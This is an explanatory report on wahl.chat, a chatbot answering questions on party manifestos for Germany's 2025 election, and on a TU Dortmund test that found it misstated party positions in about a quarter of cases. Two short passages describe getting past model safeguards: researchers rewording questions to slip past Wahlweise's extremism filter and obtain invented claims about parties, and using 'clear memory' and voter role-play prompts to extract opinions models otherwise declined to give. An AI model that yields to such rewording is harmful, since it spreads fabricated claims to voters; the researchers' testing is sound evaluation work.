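# wahl.chat: an AI chatbot on party positions in Germany's 2025 federal election, and the tests of its answers

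## What wahl.chat is and how it produces an answer

wahl.chat is a German chatbot that answers questions about the positions of political parties. It draws its answers mainly from the parties' manifestos, the programmes that parties publish before an election. Five students built it and opened it to the public in January 2025, a few weeks before Germany's federal election of 23 February. Researchers class it as a voting advice application, an online tool that helps voters compare their own views with the positions of parties.

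A user picks one or more parties and types a question in ordinary language. Huber's *German AI chatbot seeks to make it easier for voters to decide* reports examples that Michel Schimpf, one of the five developers, gave Euronews in the week of the vote: what a party wants to do for education, or how it would boost the economy. The chatbot replies with a short text that links to the passages in the manifesto, and the user can ask a follow-up or put the same question to other parties. Manifestos can run to 100 pages or more, and Schimpf justified the tool by saying that hardly anyone has time to open five of them side by side.

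### How it differs from the Wahl-O-Mat

The Wahl-O-Mat is the established German tool, offered since 2002 by the Federal Agency for Civic Education (Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, bpb). In 2025 it had 38 statements, such as that a general speed limit should apply on all motorways. Users mark each statement "agree", "neutral" or "disagree", or skip it, and can give extra weight to the ones they care about. The parties answer the same statements beforehand, and since 2009 they have added short written reasons, according to bpb's *Geschichte des Wahl-O-Mat*. A published formula then compares the two sets of answers. In the worked example in bpb's *Rechenmodell des Wahl-O-Mat* (2014), a party gets two points if its answer is the same as the user's, one point if only one of the two is neutral, and none if one agrees and the other disagrees. Under the rules in bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022),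 a weighted statement counts double and a skipped one is left out. The match is the party's points divided by the highest possible total. In the 2014 example, one party gets 44 out of 78 points, a match of 56.4%. Users see the parties they chose ranked by that percentage.

*Decision-making aid for the Bundestag election*, a guide for voters from tuenews, stresses that even with this ranking, the Wahl-O-Mat makes no recommendation. wahl.chat does less than the Wahl-O-Mat, leaving users to read what the parties want and decide for themselves which one matches their views. The introduction to Huber's article says the chatbot tries to "match" undecided voters with parties, but in the interview that follows, Schimpf talks only about answering questions and comparing parties. The other accounts of the tool, from the developers' university and the technology press, don't mention a match score either.

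The source of the positions matters more for accuracy. In the Wahl-O-Mat, each party states its own position in one of three fixed categories, and every user sees the same one. wahl.chat derives a party's position from its documents each time somebody asks. Users can therefore ask about any topic in any detail, including questions the Wahl-O-Mat never put to the parties, but no party has approved the answers.

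The developers built the tool because the Wahl-O-Mat's fixed list of 38 statements had frustrated them. In a podcast quoted in heise online's *Bundestag election*, Schimpf explained that some statements did not apply to them and that they felt they would have to research others before answering.

### Origin, money and reach

The five already knew each other from Munich and were doing research at the University of Cambridge in November 2024 when they started talking about the coming election over lunch. They had a concept within a week and a prototype after a month, according to a profile by the Technical University of Munich (TUM), *wahl.chat*. Huber's article calls the team "doctoral students", which seems to be true of only one of them. A second TUM notice, *Wahl.chat*, lists Schimpf as a doctoral candidate at Cambridge, Sebastian Maier as a psychology student at LMU Munich, and Robin Frasch,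 Roman Mayr and Anton Wyrowski as computer science students at TUM. Frasch was finishing a master's degree at the time.

Donations covered all of wahl.chat's costs. The tool runs on commercial language models, so "every new user costs money", as Frasch put it. The website gave the running costs as about €250 a day. By the week of the election, Schimpf put them closer to €500, and higher on some days. He called the expense the team's biggest problem.

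By a few days before the vote, more than 150,000 people had used wahl.chat, and the number was rising sharply. Schimpf told Huber that teachers used it in class. The publisher meinUnterricht offers worksheets and role-plays built around it. Politicians used it to look up other parties' manifestos and sometimes their own.

The usage figure for the Wahl-O-Mat is more than a hundred times that for wahl.chat, though the first counts uses and the second counts users. *Der Wahl-O-Mat im Lichte der Bundestagswahl 2025* (Marschall, 2025) puts the Wahl-O-Mat's use at 25.9 million for this election, against 3.6 million in 2002. Stefan Marschall is a political scientist in Düsseldorf whose team helps to develop the Wahl-O-Mat's statements. The early election also shortened the tool's time online. *Wahl-O-Mat for the 2025 Bundestag election hits the finish line* (2025), by its design agency 3pc, reports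 that it was available for two and a half weeks instead of the usual four.

### From question to answer

wahl.chat relies on retrieval-augmented generation, a method that first finds relevant passages in stored documents and then has a large language model write an answer from them. A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes answers word by word, with some randomness. The main model here is GPT-4o from OpenAI; heise online also names its smaller sibling, GPT-4o mini. OpenAI had released GPT-4o before the parties wrote their 2025 manifestos, so the model on its own could not be expected to know them. Retrieval supplies the missing text at the moment of the question.

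Before anyone uses the chatbot, its developers collect each party's manifesto and other policy papers and load them into a vector store. The answers can only be as complete as these documents. A vector store is a database that turns each passage into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages that have similar meanings. A search for "rent caps" can therefore find a paragraph about limiting what landlords charge, even if the word "cap" doesn't appear in it. The technical notes that wahl.chat published with its server code describe a separate collection of party documents for each election and a set of suggested questions for each party. An example in those notes refers to a short manifesto, dated 21 December 2024, from the BSW, a party founded by Sahra Wagenknecht.

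Nine researchers from TU Dortmund put the Wahl-O-Mat's 38 statements to wahl.chat, party by party, and compared the results with the parties' own answers. For example, they asked whether the Greens agreed, disagreed or were neutral on the statement that Germany should push for an end to the increased EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars.

The system turns the question into numbers in the same way and looks for the closest passages in the party's documents. Judging by the answer, it found one passage in which the Greens back the European Commission in its talks with China over the dumping of electric cars, and another in which they support countervailing duties, for instance on steel. GPT-4o then receives the question, the passages and standing instructions to work from the sources and, by Schimpf's account, to avoid judgemental adjectives. It writes a few sentences, and the site adds links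 to them.

The site's description of its rules, reproduced in *A Cautionary Tale About “Neutrally” Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025), requires answers to be "source-based", resting on the manifesto excerpts supplied to the model; neutral, presenting positions "objectively and without evaluation"; and transparent, with direct links so that readers can check them. The Dortmund team also noticed that wahl.chat blocked certain terms in its finished answers, whereas Wahlweise, a similar chatbot, blocked them in the user's question.

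After reading an answer, the user can request an assessment of the party's plan, which covers its feasibility, its short-term and long-term effects, and a conclusion. For this, wahl.chat uses Perplexity, an AI search service that gathers news reports and other material from the web. The user can also see how the party has voted on the subject in the Bundestag, the federal parliament. For example, a user could compare a promise to lower a tax with an estimate of its cost or with the party's past votes against the same cut.

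These extras answer a different kind of question from the basic tool. Readers can look up what a manifesto contains, but economists and parties disagree about whether a tax cut is affordable. An assessment that reaches a conclusion on such a question is hard to square with a rule against evaluation. The developers keep the assessment separate by making it optional, and TUM adds that the model concentrates on "high-quality sources". Users who open the assessment still get a machine-written judgement based on other people's texts rather than the party's own.

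### Where an error can enter

On electric cars, wahl.chat inferred from the passages that the Greens might be "rather against" abolishing the tariffs. This was wrong, at least by the party's own account, because the Greens had told the Wahl-O-Mat that they agreed with abolishing them. When the researchers asked again in the same words two days later, wahl.chat answered that the material contained no explicit position and counted the Greens as neutral, which didn't match the party's answer either.

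TU Dortmund's *Analyse von KI-Wahlhilfen* (2025), a collection of sample questions and answers, prints both of the chatbot's answers beside the reason the Greens gave for their position. The party's reason and both answers mention support for the Commission in its negotiations with China and a wish to protect Europe's economic interests. But the Greens also said that tariffs can only be a last resort, which explains the "agree" and is missing from both answers. Somebody who had only the passages cited in those answers could easily have made the same mistake.

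Manifestos often leave such gaps. Martin Schiele, who heads the company behind Wahlweise, says in heise online's *Electorally* that when his team used Wahl-O-Mat questions as a guide for its own chatbot, they "didn't always find a concrete answer in the manifestos". The Wahl-O-Mat avoids this problem because the parties reply to each statement directly. A chatbot that works from documents must either report that the manifesto gives no answer or guess from the closest passage. On the tariffs, wahl.chat took one approach on the first day and the other approach two days later.

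The source links offer less protection against a wrong guess than they seem to. A reader who follows a link will find a real passage, correctly reported, and will catch the mistake only by asking whether the party's supposed position follows from that passage. The wording can help. The first answer on the tariffs contained many hedges ("suggests", "may be"), which a careful user could take as a sign that the model was inferring, but a user in a hurry would probably remember only that the Greens were against them.

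Retrieval can also go wrong if the search misses the relevant passage. The Dortmund team asked in two ways whether the AfD, a right-wing party, agreed that the federal police should be allowed to use automated facial recognition at railway stations. When the question offered the three options of the Wahl-O-Mat, the chatbot answered "no", on the ground that the AfD wants to keep surveillance to the minimum necessary. When the question asked simply whether the party agreed or not, the answer was "yes", because the party calls for modern search technology and electronic surveillance by the federal police. A manifesto can easily contain both demands. The two phrasings probably brought up different passages, though the model may also have received both and relied on one. Either way, a reader who saw only one answer could not have known from it about the other demand.

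Chance also affects the answers. A language model chooses each word from a range of likely ones, so the same question with the same passages can produce a different text and sometimes a different position. Randomness may not explain every change from one day to the next. Dormuth and colleagues could not tell whether the shift on the tariffs came from the date, an update to the site or earlier messages in the same chat, which the model may take into account. Whatever the cause, two voters who ask the same question about the same party can get different answers without knowing it.

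The Dortmund team found that the positions wahl.chat gave differed from the parties' own answers in about a quarter of cases.

### The code and the 2026 elections

The developers wanted to continue the project after February 2025. They planned to add the minutes of parliamentary debates, and Frasch imagined a platform where citizens could also send their wishes to politicians. People had written to Schimpf asking for versions for other countries and in other languages.

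The team published its server code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, under a licence that allows free non-commercial use. Anyone can therefore read how the system works or build a version for another country. They would have to rewrite the instructions to the model and change how the data is organised, and they could not use the wahl.chat name without permission. Other websites can also embed the chatbot in their pages. According to wahl.chat's instructions, the site's operator needs an identification code from the team and can then choose the election and up to seven parties.

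By early 2026 the software could handle several elections at once. Its data files covered the Baden-Württemberg state election and the Munich local election, both held on 8 March 2026 (tuenews, *Decision-making aid for the state election*; Landeshauptstadt München, election page). The technical notes list these files in the development folder and explain separately how to move an election to the public site. The files are evidence that the team prepared for both elections, but they don't show whether voters could use the chatbot for either.

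The team archived the server code on 8 February 2026, four weeks before those elections, which froze it in its existing state. The project seems to have continued. MeshKore's *wahl-chat-app* (2026), a software directory entry, covers another repository from the same developers, described as the source code of the wahl.chat platform, and dates its latest activity to 8 April 2026.

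## The TU Dortmund test against the Wahl-O-Mat

Dormuth and colleagues, a team that includes statisticians and computer scientists, seem to have run the only systematic test of wahl.chat's accuracy. The Wahl-O-Mat's 38 statements came out on 6 February 2025, and the team had finished testing wahl.chat by 11 February, twelve days before the vote.

### How the test worked

The researchers used the parties' own Wahl-O-Mat answers as the answer key. Political scientists had reviewed those answers, according to a TU Dortmund press release (2025). The test covered the three parties that had formed the outgoing government (the SPD, the Greens and the FDP, a liberal pro-business party) and the two opposition parties with the highest poll ratings (the centre-right CDU and the AfD). The team left out the Left Party and the BSW but included them in a separate part of the study on general-purpose language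 models.

The researchers entered each statement into the chat in two German wordings. One offered the three options of the Wahl-O-Mat, and the other asked only whether the party agreed or not. With 38 statements, five parties and two wordings, there were 380 questions, which fits the "nearly 400 checks" that the statistician Markus Pauly, one of the nine researchers, mentioned in the press release.

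The published accounts differ on how the questions were worded. Each question in the paper names a single party, while the sample questions TU Dortmund issued with the press release use the same sentences but refer to "the individual parties" together. Anyone repeating the test would need to know which form the team used, because a question about several parties could lead the chatbot to draw on different passages or say less about each party.

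wahl.chat replies in sentences, so somebody also had to turn each reply into "agree", "neutral" or "disagree". The sample answers on Chinese car tariffs show how the team did it. It counted a reply that the Greens might be "rather against" abolishing the tariffs as a plain "disagree". It counted a reply that the documents contained no explicit position as "neutral". Both choices are reasonable, but they affect what the error rates mean. A cautious guess weighs as much as a firm claim. And a chatbot that reports finding nothing gets the same mark as one that reports a party to be neutral, although a voter would take these as two different messages.

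### A quarter of the answers

Dormuth and colleagues counted a deviation whenever the chatbot attributed a different position to a party from the one the party gave the Wahl-O-Mat. They found deviations in 25% of cases, with rates for single parties between 21% and 32%. The chatbot reversed the party's position in 21 of 380 answers (5.53%), turning "agree" into "disagree" or the reverse.

The remaining deviations must involve "neutral", since there are only three positions. The paper reports mix-ups of this kind, in either direction, for 18% of statements with the three-option wording and 21% with the agree-or-not wording. Each wording accounts for 190 questions. Converted into whole answers, the percentages add up:

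| Type of deviation | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Involving "neutral", three-option wording | 18% of 190 | 34 |
| Involving "neutral", agree-or-not wording | 21% of 190 | 40 |
| Opposite answers, both wordings | 5.53% of 380 | 21 |
| All deviations | 25% of 380 | 95 |

This is an interpretation of the paper. Dormuth and colleagues don't do this calculation, and they mention the 18% and 21% in a passage about how the two wordings differ, so the sentence could mean something else. But that is unlikely because the counts fit the overall rate so closely.

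If the reading is right, nearly four in five deviations confused a neutral position with a definite one. Some will have left voters with too little information, for example when the chatbot found no clear position although the party had one. Others will have credited a neutral party with a view it had not expressed. The paper gives no separate figures for the two kinds of error, which would be useful because the second is more likely to mislead.

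The agree-or-not wording also made some errors hard to avoid. If a party had told the Wahl-O-Mat that it was neutral, the chatbot could match that answer only by choosing neither option. This may be why the wording produced slightly more mix-ups, though the difference was only six answers.

Random guessing among the three positions would be right a third of the time, so wahl.chat did far better than chance. Its error rate is still high for a tool that tells voters where parties stand. A voter who asked about all five parties on one of these issues would, on average, have got at least one wrong position.

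### Two errors up close

One of the 38 statements was that people should still be allowed to run new heating systems entirely on fossil fuels such as gas or oil. The FDP and the CDU agreed, but wahl.chat reported the opposite for both parties in both wordings. These four answers make up almost a fifth of all the opposite answers in the test.

The reply about the FDP shows how the mistake came about. It begins with the party's support for innovative and climate-friendly heating, its emphasis on openness to different technologies, and its reliance on market instruments such as trading in CO2 certificates. From this, the chatbot inferred that the party "could be opposed to the exclusive use of fossil fuels in new heating systems".

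But the statement was about what the law should permit. A party can hope that most people will buy heat pumps and still reject a ban on gas boilers. Two of the three points suggest that the FDP would agree with the statement. Openness to technologies usually means leaving the choice of heating system to the buyer, and certificate trading puts a price on emissions without forbidding any boiler. The chatbot seems to have had suitable material but to have answered a slightly different question, whether the FDP likes fossil heating.

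With the agree-or-not wording, wahl.chat repeated its German text word for word but put "No" in front of it. The evidence was no stronger than before, but a reader who read only the "No" would have mistaken a guess for a fact.

The error on facial recognition was different because the AfD's reported position changed from against to in favour when the wording changed. At least one of the two answers therefore deviated from the party's own position.

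The tone of the two answers doesn't help in choosing between them. In the answer that put the AfD against the software, the chatbot wrote that the party "rejects" it and wants full transparency towards citizens. In the answer that put the AfD in favour, it wrote only that the party's demand for modern search technology "could include" facial recognition. The first answer is based on a general demand to keep surveillance to a minimum, which is no more specific about cameras at stations than the demand for modern technology, though a careful reader would probably have trusted that answer more because it is firmer.

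Dormuth and colleagues describe such contradictions as "seldom" and saw no big differences overall between wahl.chat's answers to the two wordings.

However, the procedure may have made the chatbot look more consistent than it was. The team typed the statements into the chat one after another, so earlier messages could have affected later replies. If the earlier answer on heating was still in the chat when the team asked the second question, the model may have repeated it. That would explain the identical text, but a system set to low randomness could also produce the same sentences twice from the same passages.

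### The comparison with Wahlweise

The team put the same statements about the same parties, in the same wordings, to Wahlweise, a similar chatbot at wahlweise.info, and finished this part of the test by 13 February. Wahlweise deviated from the parties' own answers in 54% of cases, more than twice the rate of wahl.chat.

Wahlweise also reacted much more strongly to the wording. With three options, it tended to call parties neutral, and its rate of correct answers ranged from 26%, which is worse than random guessing, to 50% depending on the party. When the question was only whether the party agreed or not, the rate rose to between 47% and 58%, but the chatbot tended to answer "no". In 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement, a position that had been "neutral" or "agree" with three options became "disagree", and none moved the other way.

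The researchers' examples suggest that Wahlweise treated missing information as opposition. The CDU was neutral on whether the law should restrict the right to strike in critical infrastructure companies. When asked whether the CDU agreed or not, Wahlweise answered that the party did not, because there was "no indication" that it wanted such a restriction. When given three options, Wahlweise answered that the CDU agreed, saying that the party's plans for flexible working hours implied it might be open to the idea.

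Wahlweise made a more serious error about the SPD. The party agreed that Germany should continue its military support for Ukraine, and its manifesto explicitly backs this. Wahlweise first reported that the SPD had no clear position and then, with the agree-or-not wording, that it disagreed. None of the wahl.chat errors the team printed comes with a manifesto passage that contradicts it so plainly.

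Two differences in procedure make the comparison a little less exact than the percentages suggest, though neither is likely to account for the whole gap of 29 percentage points. For Wahlweise, the team opened a new chat for every question, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. This may account for some of the gap in steadiness between the tools. Wahlweise also refused some questions, including every question on the abortion statement, and the team counted refusals as "neutral". Some of the 54% therefore consists of refusals rather than false answers.

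The comparison shows that a high error rate is not inherent in the method. Both tools use a large language model to answer questions about party programmes, and one made less than half as many errors as the other. Because the team tested each chatbot only as a finished product, the test cannot show how much the language model, the stored documents, the search and the instructions each contributed to the difference.

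Wahlweise had an input filter meant to block questions on extremist topics, but the researchers got past it with simple changes to their questions and obtained invented claims about parties. They did not systematically test wahl.chat for this kind of manipulation, which was difficult to do because wahl.chat blocked terms in the finished answer rather than in the question. How well it would have resisted is therefore unknown.

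### How the results became public

TU Dortmund issued its press release on 18 February, five days before the election. In a note at the end, the university explained that the team was still refining the results. The researchers thought it right to point out before the vote that AI voting aids also need scientific checks, because the election was so close and the media were reporting on the new tools. They posted the paper on 21 February as a preprint, a version released before journal publication, and revised it on 7 April.

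On 26 February, three days after the election, the university updated its account. The English version, TU Dortmund's *TU Team Investigates Error Susceptibility of AI Voting Aids* (2025), now includes the share of opposite answers from wahl.chat, rounded to six percent. The original release didn't give this figure, so a voter who read it before the election learned that a quarter of the answers deviated but not that most of these deviations were not reversals. The university also corrected its initial claim that the Wahlweise filter blocked all 56 sensitive terms. The corrected count is 54 terms, of which Wahlweise blocked or failed to process 52. The main results, 25% and 54%, stayed the same.

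Both versions open with the claim that the AI answers sometimes depart strongly from the party programmes. The test did not establish this for wahl.chat, because the researchers compared its answers with what the parties had told the Wahl-O-Mat. A chatbot can miss that position while reporting the programme correctly, as wahl.chat did on the car tariffs. Emmanuel Müller, the scientific director of the research centre behind the study, also said that user input heavily influences the answers. This was true of Wahlweise, but wahl.chat's results barely changed between the two wordings, though the team saw its answers vary from day to day.

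On 12 March 2026, idw (2026), a news service for research institutions, honoured three of the 98 press offices that had entered its competition for the best science press releases of the previous year. TU Dortmund came second for its press release on the study, according to RC Trust (2026), Müller's research centre. The jury judged editorial quality, news value and useful extras such as links, so the award adds no evidence about the chatbots. In its notice on the prize, TU Dortmund's computer science department summed up the study by writing that people who ask "these systems" about party positions often get incorrect answers. That summary leaves out that one system did much better than the other.

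No German newspaper, broadcaster or consumer group appears to have published a test of wahl.chat with a stated method and an error rate. The press coverage mainly described what the tool could do. heise online presented it among several alternatives to the Wahl-O-Mat and described its functions without checking its answers. Euronews published its interview with Michel Schimpf on 19 February, the day after the Dortmund press release. Huber asked whether a chatbot could ever be fully objective and how the team dealt with bias, but the article does not mention the Dortmund figures.

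## Whether the errors show political bias, and what the developers say

The Dortmund paper reports that large language models, when pressed for their own opinions, give answers close to those of left-wing parties. It also reports that wahl.chat, which runs on one of the left-leaning models, misreports party positions in about a quarter of cases. The paper's introduction raises the question of whether such tools "inherit biases from the underlying language models", but its tests do not connect the two results, so they don't show that wahl.chat's errors lean left too. A chatbot can make many errors without political bias, which would be a systematic tilt for or against some parties.

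### The opinions of the underlying models

Dormuth and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it had a neutral, favourable or unfavourable view of each of the 38 statements, and which ones it would weight. They did this five times and scored the answers with the Wahl-O-Mat's formula, as if a voter had given them. The average match was 80.7% with the Left Party, 79.6% with the Greens, 75.3% with the SPD, 47.5% with the CDU and 26.9% with the AfD. Two versions of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, also matched the left-of-centre parties much more closely than the CDU, the FDP or the AfD.

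The team needed special prompts to get these answers. They used the prompt "clear memory" to get a direct reply from GPT-4o, and when that failed, they asked the model to behave like a human. One DeepSeek version gave explicit answers only when told to take the role of a voter. Otherwise, it replied that it was neutral because an AI has no personal opinions.

Such prompts make the result harder to interpret. A model told to answer as a voter has to choose what kind of voter to be, and the percentages may partly reflect that choice. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests of language models for the German public sector, avoided the problem by not asking for the model's own position on Wahl-O-Mat statements. GPT-4o's match with the CDU and the Left Party also varied between the five runs, with standard deviations of 10 and 12 percentage points. But its match with the Greens was more than 50 points higher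 than its match with the AfD, a gap far too large for that variation to explain.

Other researchers have found the same lean without role-play. In *GermanPartiesQA* (2024), Batzner, Stocker and colleagues put 418 statements from eleven German elections to six commercial models, including GPT-4o. They told the models to answer every statement and counted refusals as neutral. All six models gave answers closer to the positions of the left and green parties, and GPT-4o leaned further that way than its predecessor. In *Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Kurtulus and Kruspe asked an older ChatGPT model, Grok and DeepSeek for their stance on the 38 statements from 2025, a hundred times each. With German prompts, the ChatGPT model gave the same answer as the Greens on 84% of statements, the SPD on 76% and the AfD on 26%. Kurtulus and Kruspe called this a leaning rather than strong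 partisanship because the leading parties' scores were so close.

In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) compared seven freely available models and found that the larger ones leaned further left. They used each model's agreement with the parties to allot seats in an imaginary Bundestag, then measured how far the average seat lay from the centre. It was 9% to the left for the smallest models and 22% to the left for the largest. By the same measure, the newly elected Bundestag was 37% to the right.

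All of these studies asked models for their own views, and the lean can look quite different when the task changes. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate policy, and asked which party each voter should choose. The model suggested the AfD about one and a half times as often as a conventional matching formula did, and hardly ever suggested the Left Party or the BSW.

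Grok is an even clearer case. In Kurtulus and Kruspe's test, a small Grok model came out closest to the Greens when asked in English. In *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen*, Fratzscher (2026) asked a later version, SuperGrok, and four other chatbots to forecast the effects of possible German governments. SuperGrok rated an AfD government the most effective on nearly half of the economic and social indicators, while the other four almost never did. The two tests used different versions of Grok and different tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either. Still, nobody could have predicted the second result from the first, and wahl.chat has a third task, reporting what a party thinks.

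### What the errors by party show

The Dortmund team found that wahl.chat deviated most often on the Greens, in 32% of cases, and least often on the AfD, in 21%. If GPT-4o's opinions had passed straight into the answers, there would have been few errors for the Greens, whose positions are mostly the same as the model's, and a great many for the AfD. Opposite answers were most frequent for the FDP and the CDU, at 7.9% each.

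With 38 statements and two wordings, there were 76 questions about each party, so the percentages convert into small whole numbers. The paper gives party figures only for the extremes, but these also limit what the others can be:

| Party | Match with GPT-4o's own opinions | wahl.chat's deviations (of 76) | Opposite answers (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 79.6% | 24 | 5 or fewer |
| SPD | 75.3% | 17 to 23 | 5 or fewer |
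| CDU | 47.5% | 17 to 23 | 6 |
| FDP | 40.6% | 17 to 23 | 6 |
| AfD | 26.9% | 16 | 5 or fewer |

wahl.chat got the AfD's positions wrong about one time in five. If it had presented GPT-4o's own opinions as the AfD's, it would have been wrong roughly three times out of four. The manifesto passages must therefore have determined most of the answers, as the developers intended. GPT-4o's political lean could still affect the answers in unclear cases, where the model has to guess, but there is no sign of that in the numbers.

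The error counts are not good evidence of a bias against the Greens either. Dormuth and colleagues published no test of whether the differences between parties could be due to chance, but their figures allow a rough one. If wahl.chat's true error rate were 25% for every party, each party's 76 answers would contain 19 deviations on average, with a standard deviation of √(76 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 3.8. Among five such parties, the highest and lowest counts would typically differ by about 2.3 standard deviations, or nearly nine answers. The actual gap between the Greens and the AfD was eight, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more often than not.

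The usual test for two proportions can compare just the parties with the highest and lowest counts, 24 out of 76 and 16 out of 76. If their true rates were equal, the probability of a gap at least this large would be about 14%, well above the customary 5% limit. Even that result overstates the evidence for a difference, because these two parties were chosen only for their extreme counts.

Both calculations assume the 76 answers are independent, but the answers come in pairs about the same statement, and wahl.chat often gave the same answer to both wordings. Such pairs contain less information than separate questions would, so the gaps expected from chance are even larger than calculated.

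None of this proves that wahl.chat treats all parties equally, because the test was too small to detect anything but a very large difference. On the same assumptions, the highest and lowest counts would have had to differ by about 15 answers for chance to be an unlikely explanation. *Polistemics* (2026), an evaluation of language models as sources of political information, uses a simpler rule and flags a party whose result is at least 15 percentage points from the average of the others. The Greens' error rate was 8 points above that average and the AfD's was 5 points below it, so the rule would have flagged neither. The test also left out the Left Party, which would have been especially interesting to check for favourable treatment because it is the party closest to GPT-4o's own opinions.

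The figures for opposite answers are even weaker evidence. The FDP and the CDU had six each, and the other three parties had nine in total. The statement on fossil-fuel heating accounts for two of the FDP's six and two of the CDU's. Without it, the two parties would have four each, compared with an average of three for the others.

Even a large and reliable difference in error counts would not show whom the errors favour, because a count doesn't record whether each error helped or hurt a party. On heating, wahl.chat wrongly reported that the CDU and the FDP opposed new systems run entirely on fossil fuels. This made two centre-right parties look greener than they are, which someone could cite as left-wing bias, but the net effect depends on who was asking. A voter worried about the climate would have thought better of both parties after reading the answer, while a voter who wanted a new gas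 boiler would have thought worse of them.

To detect political bias, researchers would have to record which way each error moved a party, for example left or right, and check whether the movements cancel out. They could also count how often an error brought a party closer to GPT-4o's own answer on that statement. The Dortmund team must have had most of the data for this. Their paper refers to a table with the exact results for wahl.chat, but the reference is broken and the table seems to be missing from the April version.

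### The Wahl-O-Mat as a yardstick

The answer key may also skew the comparison between parties. Martin Schiele of Wahlweise pointed out to heise online that the parties' Wahl-O-Mat answers do not necessarily appear in their manifestos. A party that takes some of its positions only when it fills in the questionnaire will therefore produce more deviations than one that sticks closely to its manifesto, even if the chatbot handles both manifestos equally well.

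The Greens' answer on tariffs on Chinese cars could be a case of this. The party had marked "agree" to abolishing them, but wahl.chat first answered that it opposed this, and two days later found no explicit position. In TU Dortmund's press release, Marlies Hafer, a statistician on the Dortmund team, called both answers false.

By the Wahl-O-Mat's standard she was right, but the party's explanation hardly reads like an "agree". The version TU Dortmund printed opens with a complaint that China's subsidies cause unfair competition for European companies, and ends with a promise to reduce Germany's dependence on China. The closest the party comes to calling for the tariffs to be abolished is one sentence describing them as a last resort. Somebody who read the explanation without the "agree" above it would probably guess "neutral" or "disagree".

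The second answer therefore deserves a better mark than the first, although the test counted both as deviations. Judging by the cited passages, the second answer described the manifesto fairly and usefully told the user that the manifesto does not settle the question. The first answer drew a conclusion that the passages did not support.

Nobody knows how many of the roughly 95 deviations are like the second answer. To find out, several people could answer the 38 statements from the manifestos alone, without seeing what the parties told the Wahl-O-Mat. If careful readers also missed the official position in, say, one case out of ten, a good part of the 25% would come from the documents and not from the chatbot. If they rarely missed it, the Dortmund figure would measure the chatbot's own mistakes. The heating errors would probably remain errors either way, since the passages wahl.chat cited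 for the FDP pointed towards the party's actual position.

Researchers could also replace the parties' answers with the judgement of experts. An announcement by the Rhine-Main Universities, *RMU scientists develop Wahl-O-Mat alternative “Party-Check”*, describes a voting aid from 2026 that does this, and Atkinson and Saproza took their party positions from a survey of political scientists. Experts have no interest in making a party look good, but they can misjudge it, and many voters will care more about its official commitments. Neither the parties' answers nor expert judgement is quite the right standard for a chatbot that promises answers from manifestos.

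### Other limits of the test

The researchers left the neutral option out of one of the two wordings, and they also couldn't clear wahl.chat's memory between questions. They entered the statements party by party, so a misunderstanding early in a chat could have affected several answers about the same party and raised that party's error count.

It is also unclear how many answers the results are based on. Dormuth and colleagues write that they ran most of their tests on the two chatbots five times to reduce the effect of chance. But the total of almost 400 checks corresponds to one answer per question, and they do not explain how they reduced five answers to one. If they took the most frequent answer, the error rate would describe wahl.chat's typical behaviour. If they counted only one run, another run could have produced somewhat different figures, especially for individual parties.

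The most serious limit is that the team could not reproduce all of its findings, particularly those for wahl.chat, in spot checks between 18 and 21 February. The researchers suspected that the cause was GPT-4o and Perplexity, or changes the developers had made to the site. They write that they should have repeated the questions at regular intervals, for example every day, to separate these causes from randomness. They had 17 days between the release of the statements and the election. The 25% figure therefore applies only to early February, and the order of the parties, which rests on a handful of answers, could easily have been different a week later.

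### What the developers say

The developers' fullest statement on bias came in Michel Schimpf's interview with Huber of Euronews. Schimpf agreed that it was hard to keep a chatbot completely objective, but asked what the alternatives were. He said that the news, Facebook and X aren't always completely objective either. He accepted that AI has a problem with objectivity but expected it to be "much less of a problem than with other sources".

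This is a fair point about social media, but social media is a low standard. Someone who wants to know the FDP's position on heating could also use the Wahl-O-Mat or search the party's manifesto for "heating". Both would have been more reliable than wahl.chat on the statements in the Dortmund test, the Wahl-O-Mat by definition. Schimpf offered no measurements to support the comparison with other sources, and no study seems to have made it.

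He said the team guards against bias by instructing the chatbot to avoid judgemental adjectives and by providing links that take users to the source with one click. He added that users always need their own common sense. The instruction can stop the chatbot from calling a proposal reckless, but it has no effect on whether the chatbot attributes the right proposal to the party. The false answer about the FDP and heating contained nothing hostile and even credited the party with "innovative and climate-friendly" ideas. The links are more useful, provided that users read the passage and check that the chatbot's answer follows from it.

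Schimpf also acknowledged that models partly take on the characteristics of the data behind them, but he thought it "very difficult to say at the moment" whether something was more left-wing or more right-wing. That was too cautious for GPT-4o's opinions, since Batzner and colleagues had reported a left-green tendency the year before, but it was reasonable for wahl.chat's answers and still is. If the direction is that hard to determine, though, there is little basis for his verdict that the instruction to be objective "works very well". His only evidence was that the answers read as "very rational" and could have been much more sensational.

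Schiele's team at Wahlweise did more than give the model instructions. According to his account in heise online, they replaced the parties' names in the stored programmes with aliases so that the model could not identify whose text it was summarising. None of the published descriptions of wahl.chat mention a similar step. Aliases are a sensible precaution against bias triggered by a party's name, though distinctive wording may still reveal the party. Wahlweise nevertheless deviated from the parties' answers more than twice as often as wahl.chat, so removing this source of bias did not make its answers accurate.

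The project's other statements are about its aims. TUM describes the answers as "designed to be fact-based, neutral and transparent", and the page for the server code gives wahl.chat's goal as answers that can be "substantiated with sources". In its profile of the developers, TUM says the project needs funding that will continue to guarantee its objectivity. None of these texts gives an error rate or describes a test of the answers against the parties' positions. Schimpf came closest to discussing errors when he told Euronews that users had sent feedback and that "some things don't work that well yet", but he didn't name any.

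The developers do not appear to have replied publicly to the Dortmund study. Schimpf does not discuss it in his Euronews interview, which he may have given before he knew the results. He made his podcast remarks about the Wahl-O-Mat in January, before the test began. The press release contains no comment from the developers, and neither the TUM profile nor the code page mentions the study.

The developers' silence doesn't show whether they accepted the criticism. Five students were running a fast-growing service in the last days before an election, and they may have had no time to answer or preferred to fix the tool. The researchers could not reproduce all the results of the main test in spot checks, but no public record shows whether the developers had changed anything in the meantime.

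## What studies of similar tools add to the debate

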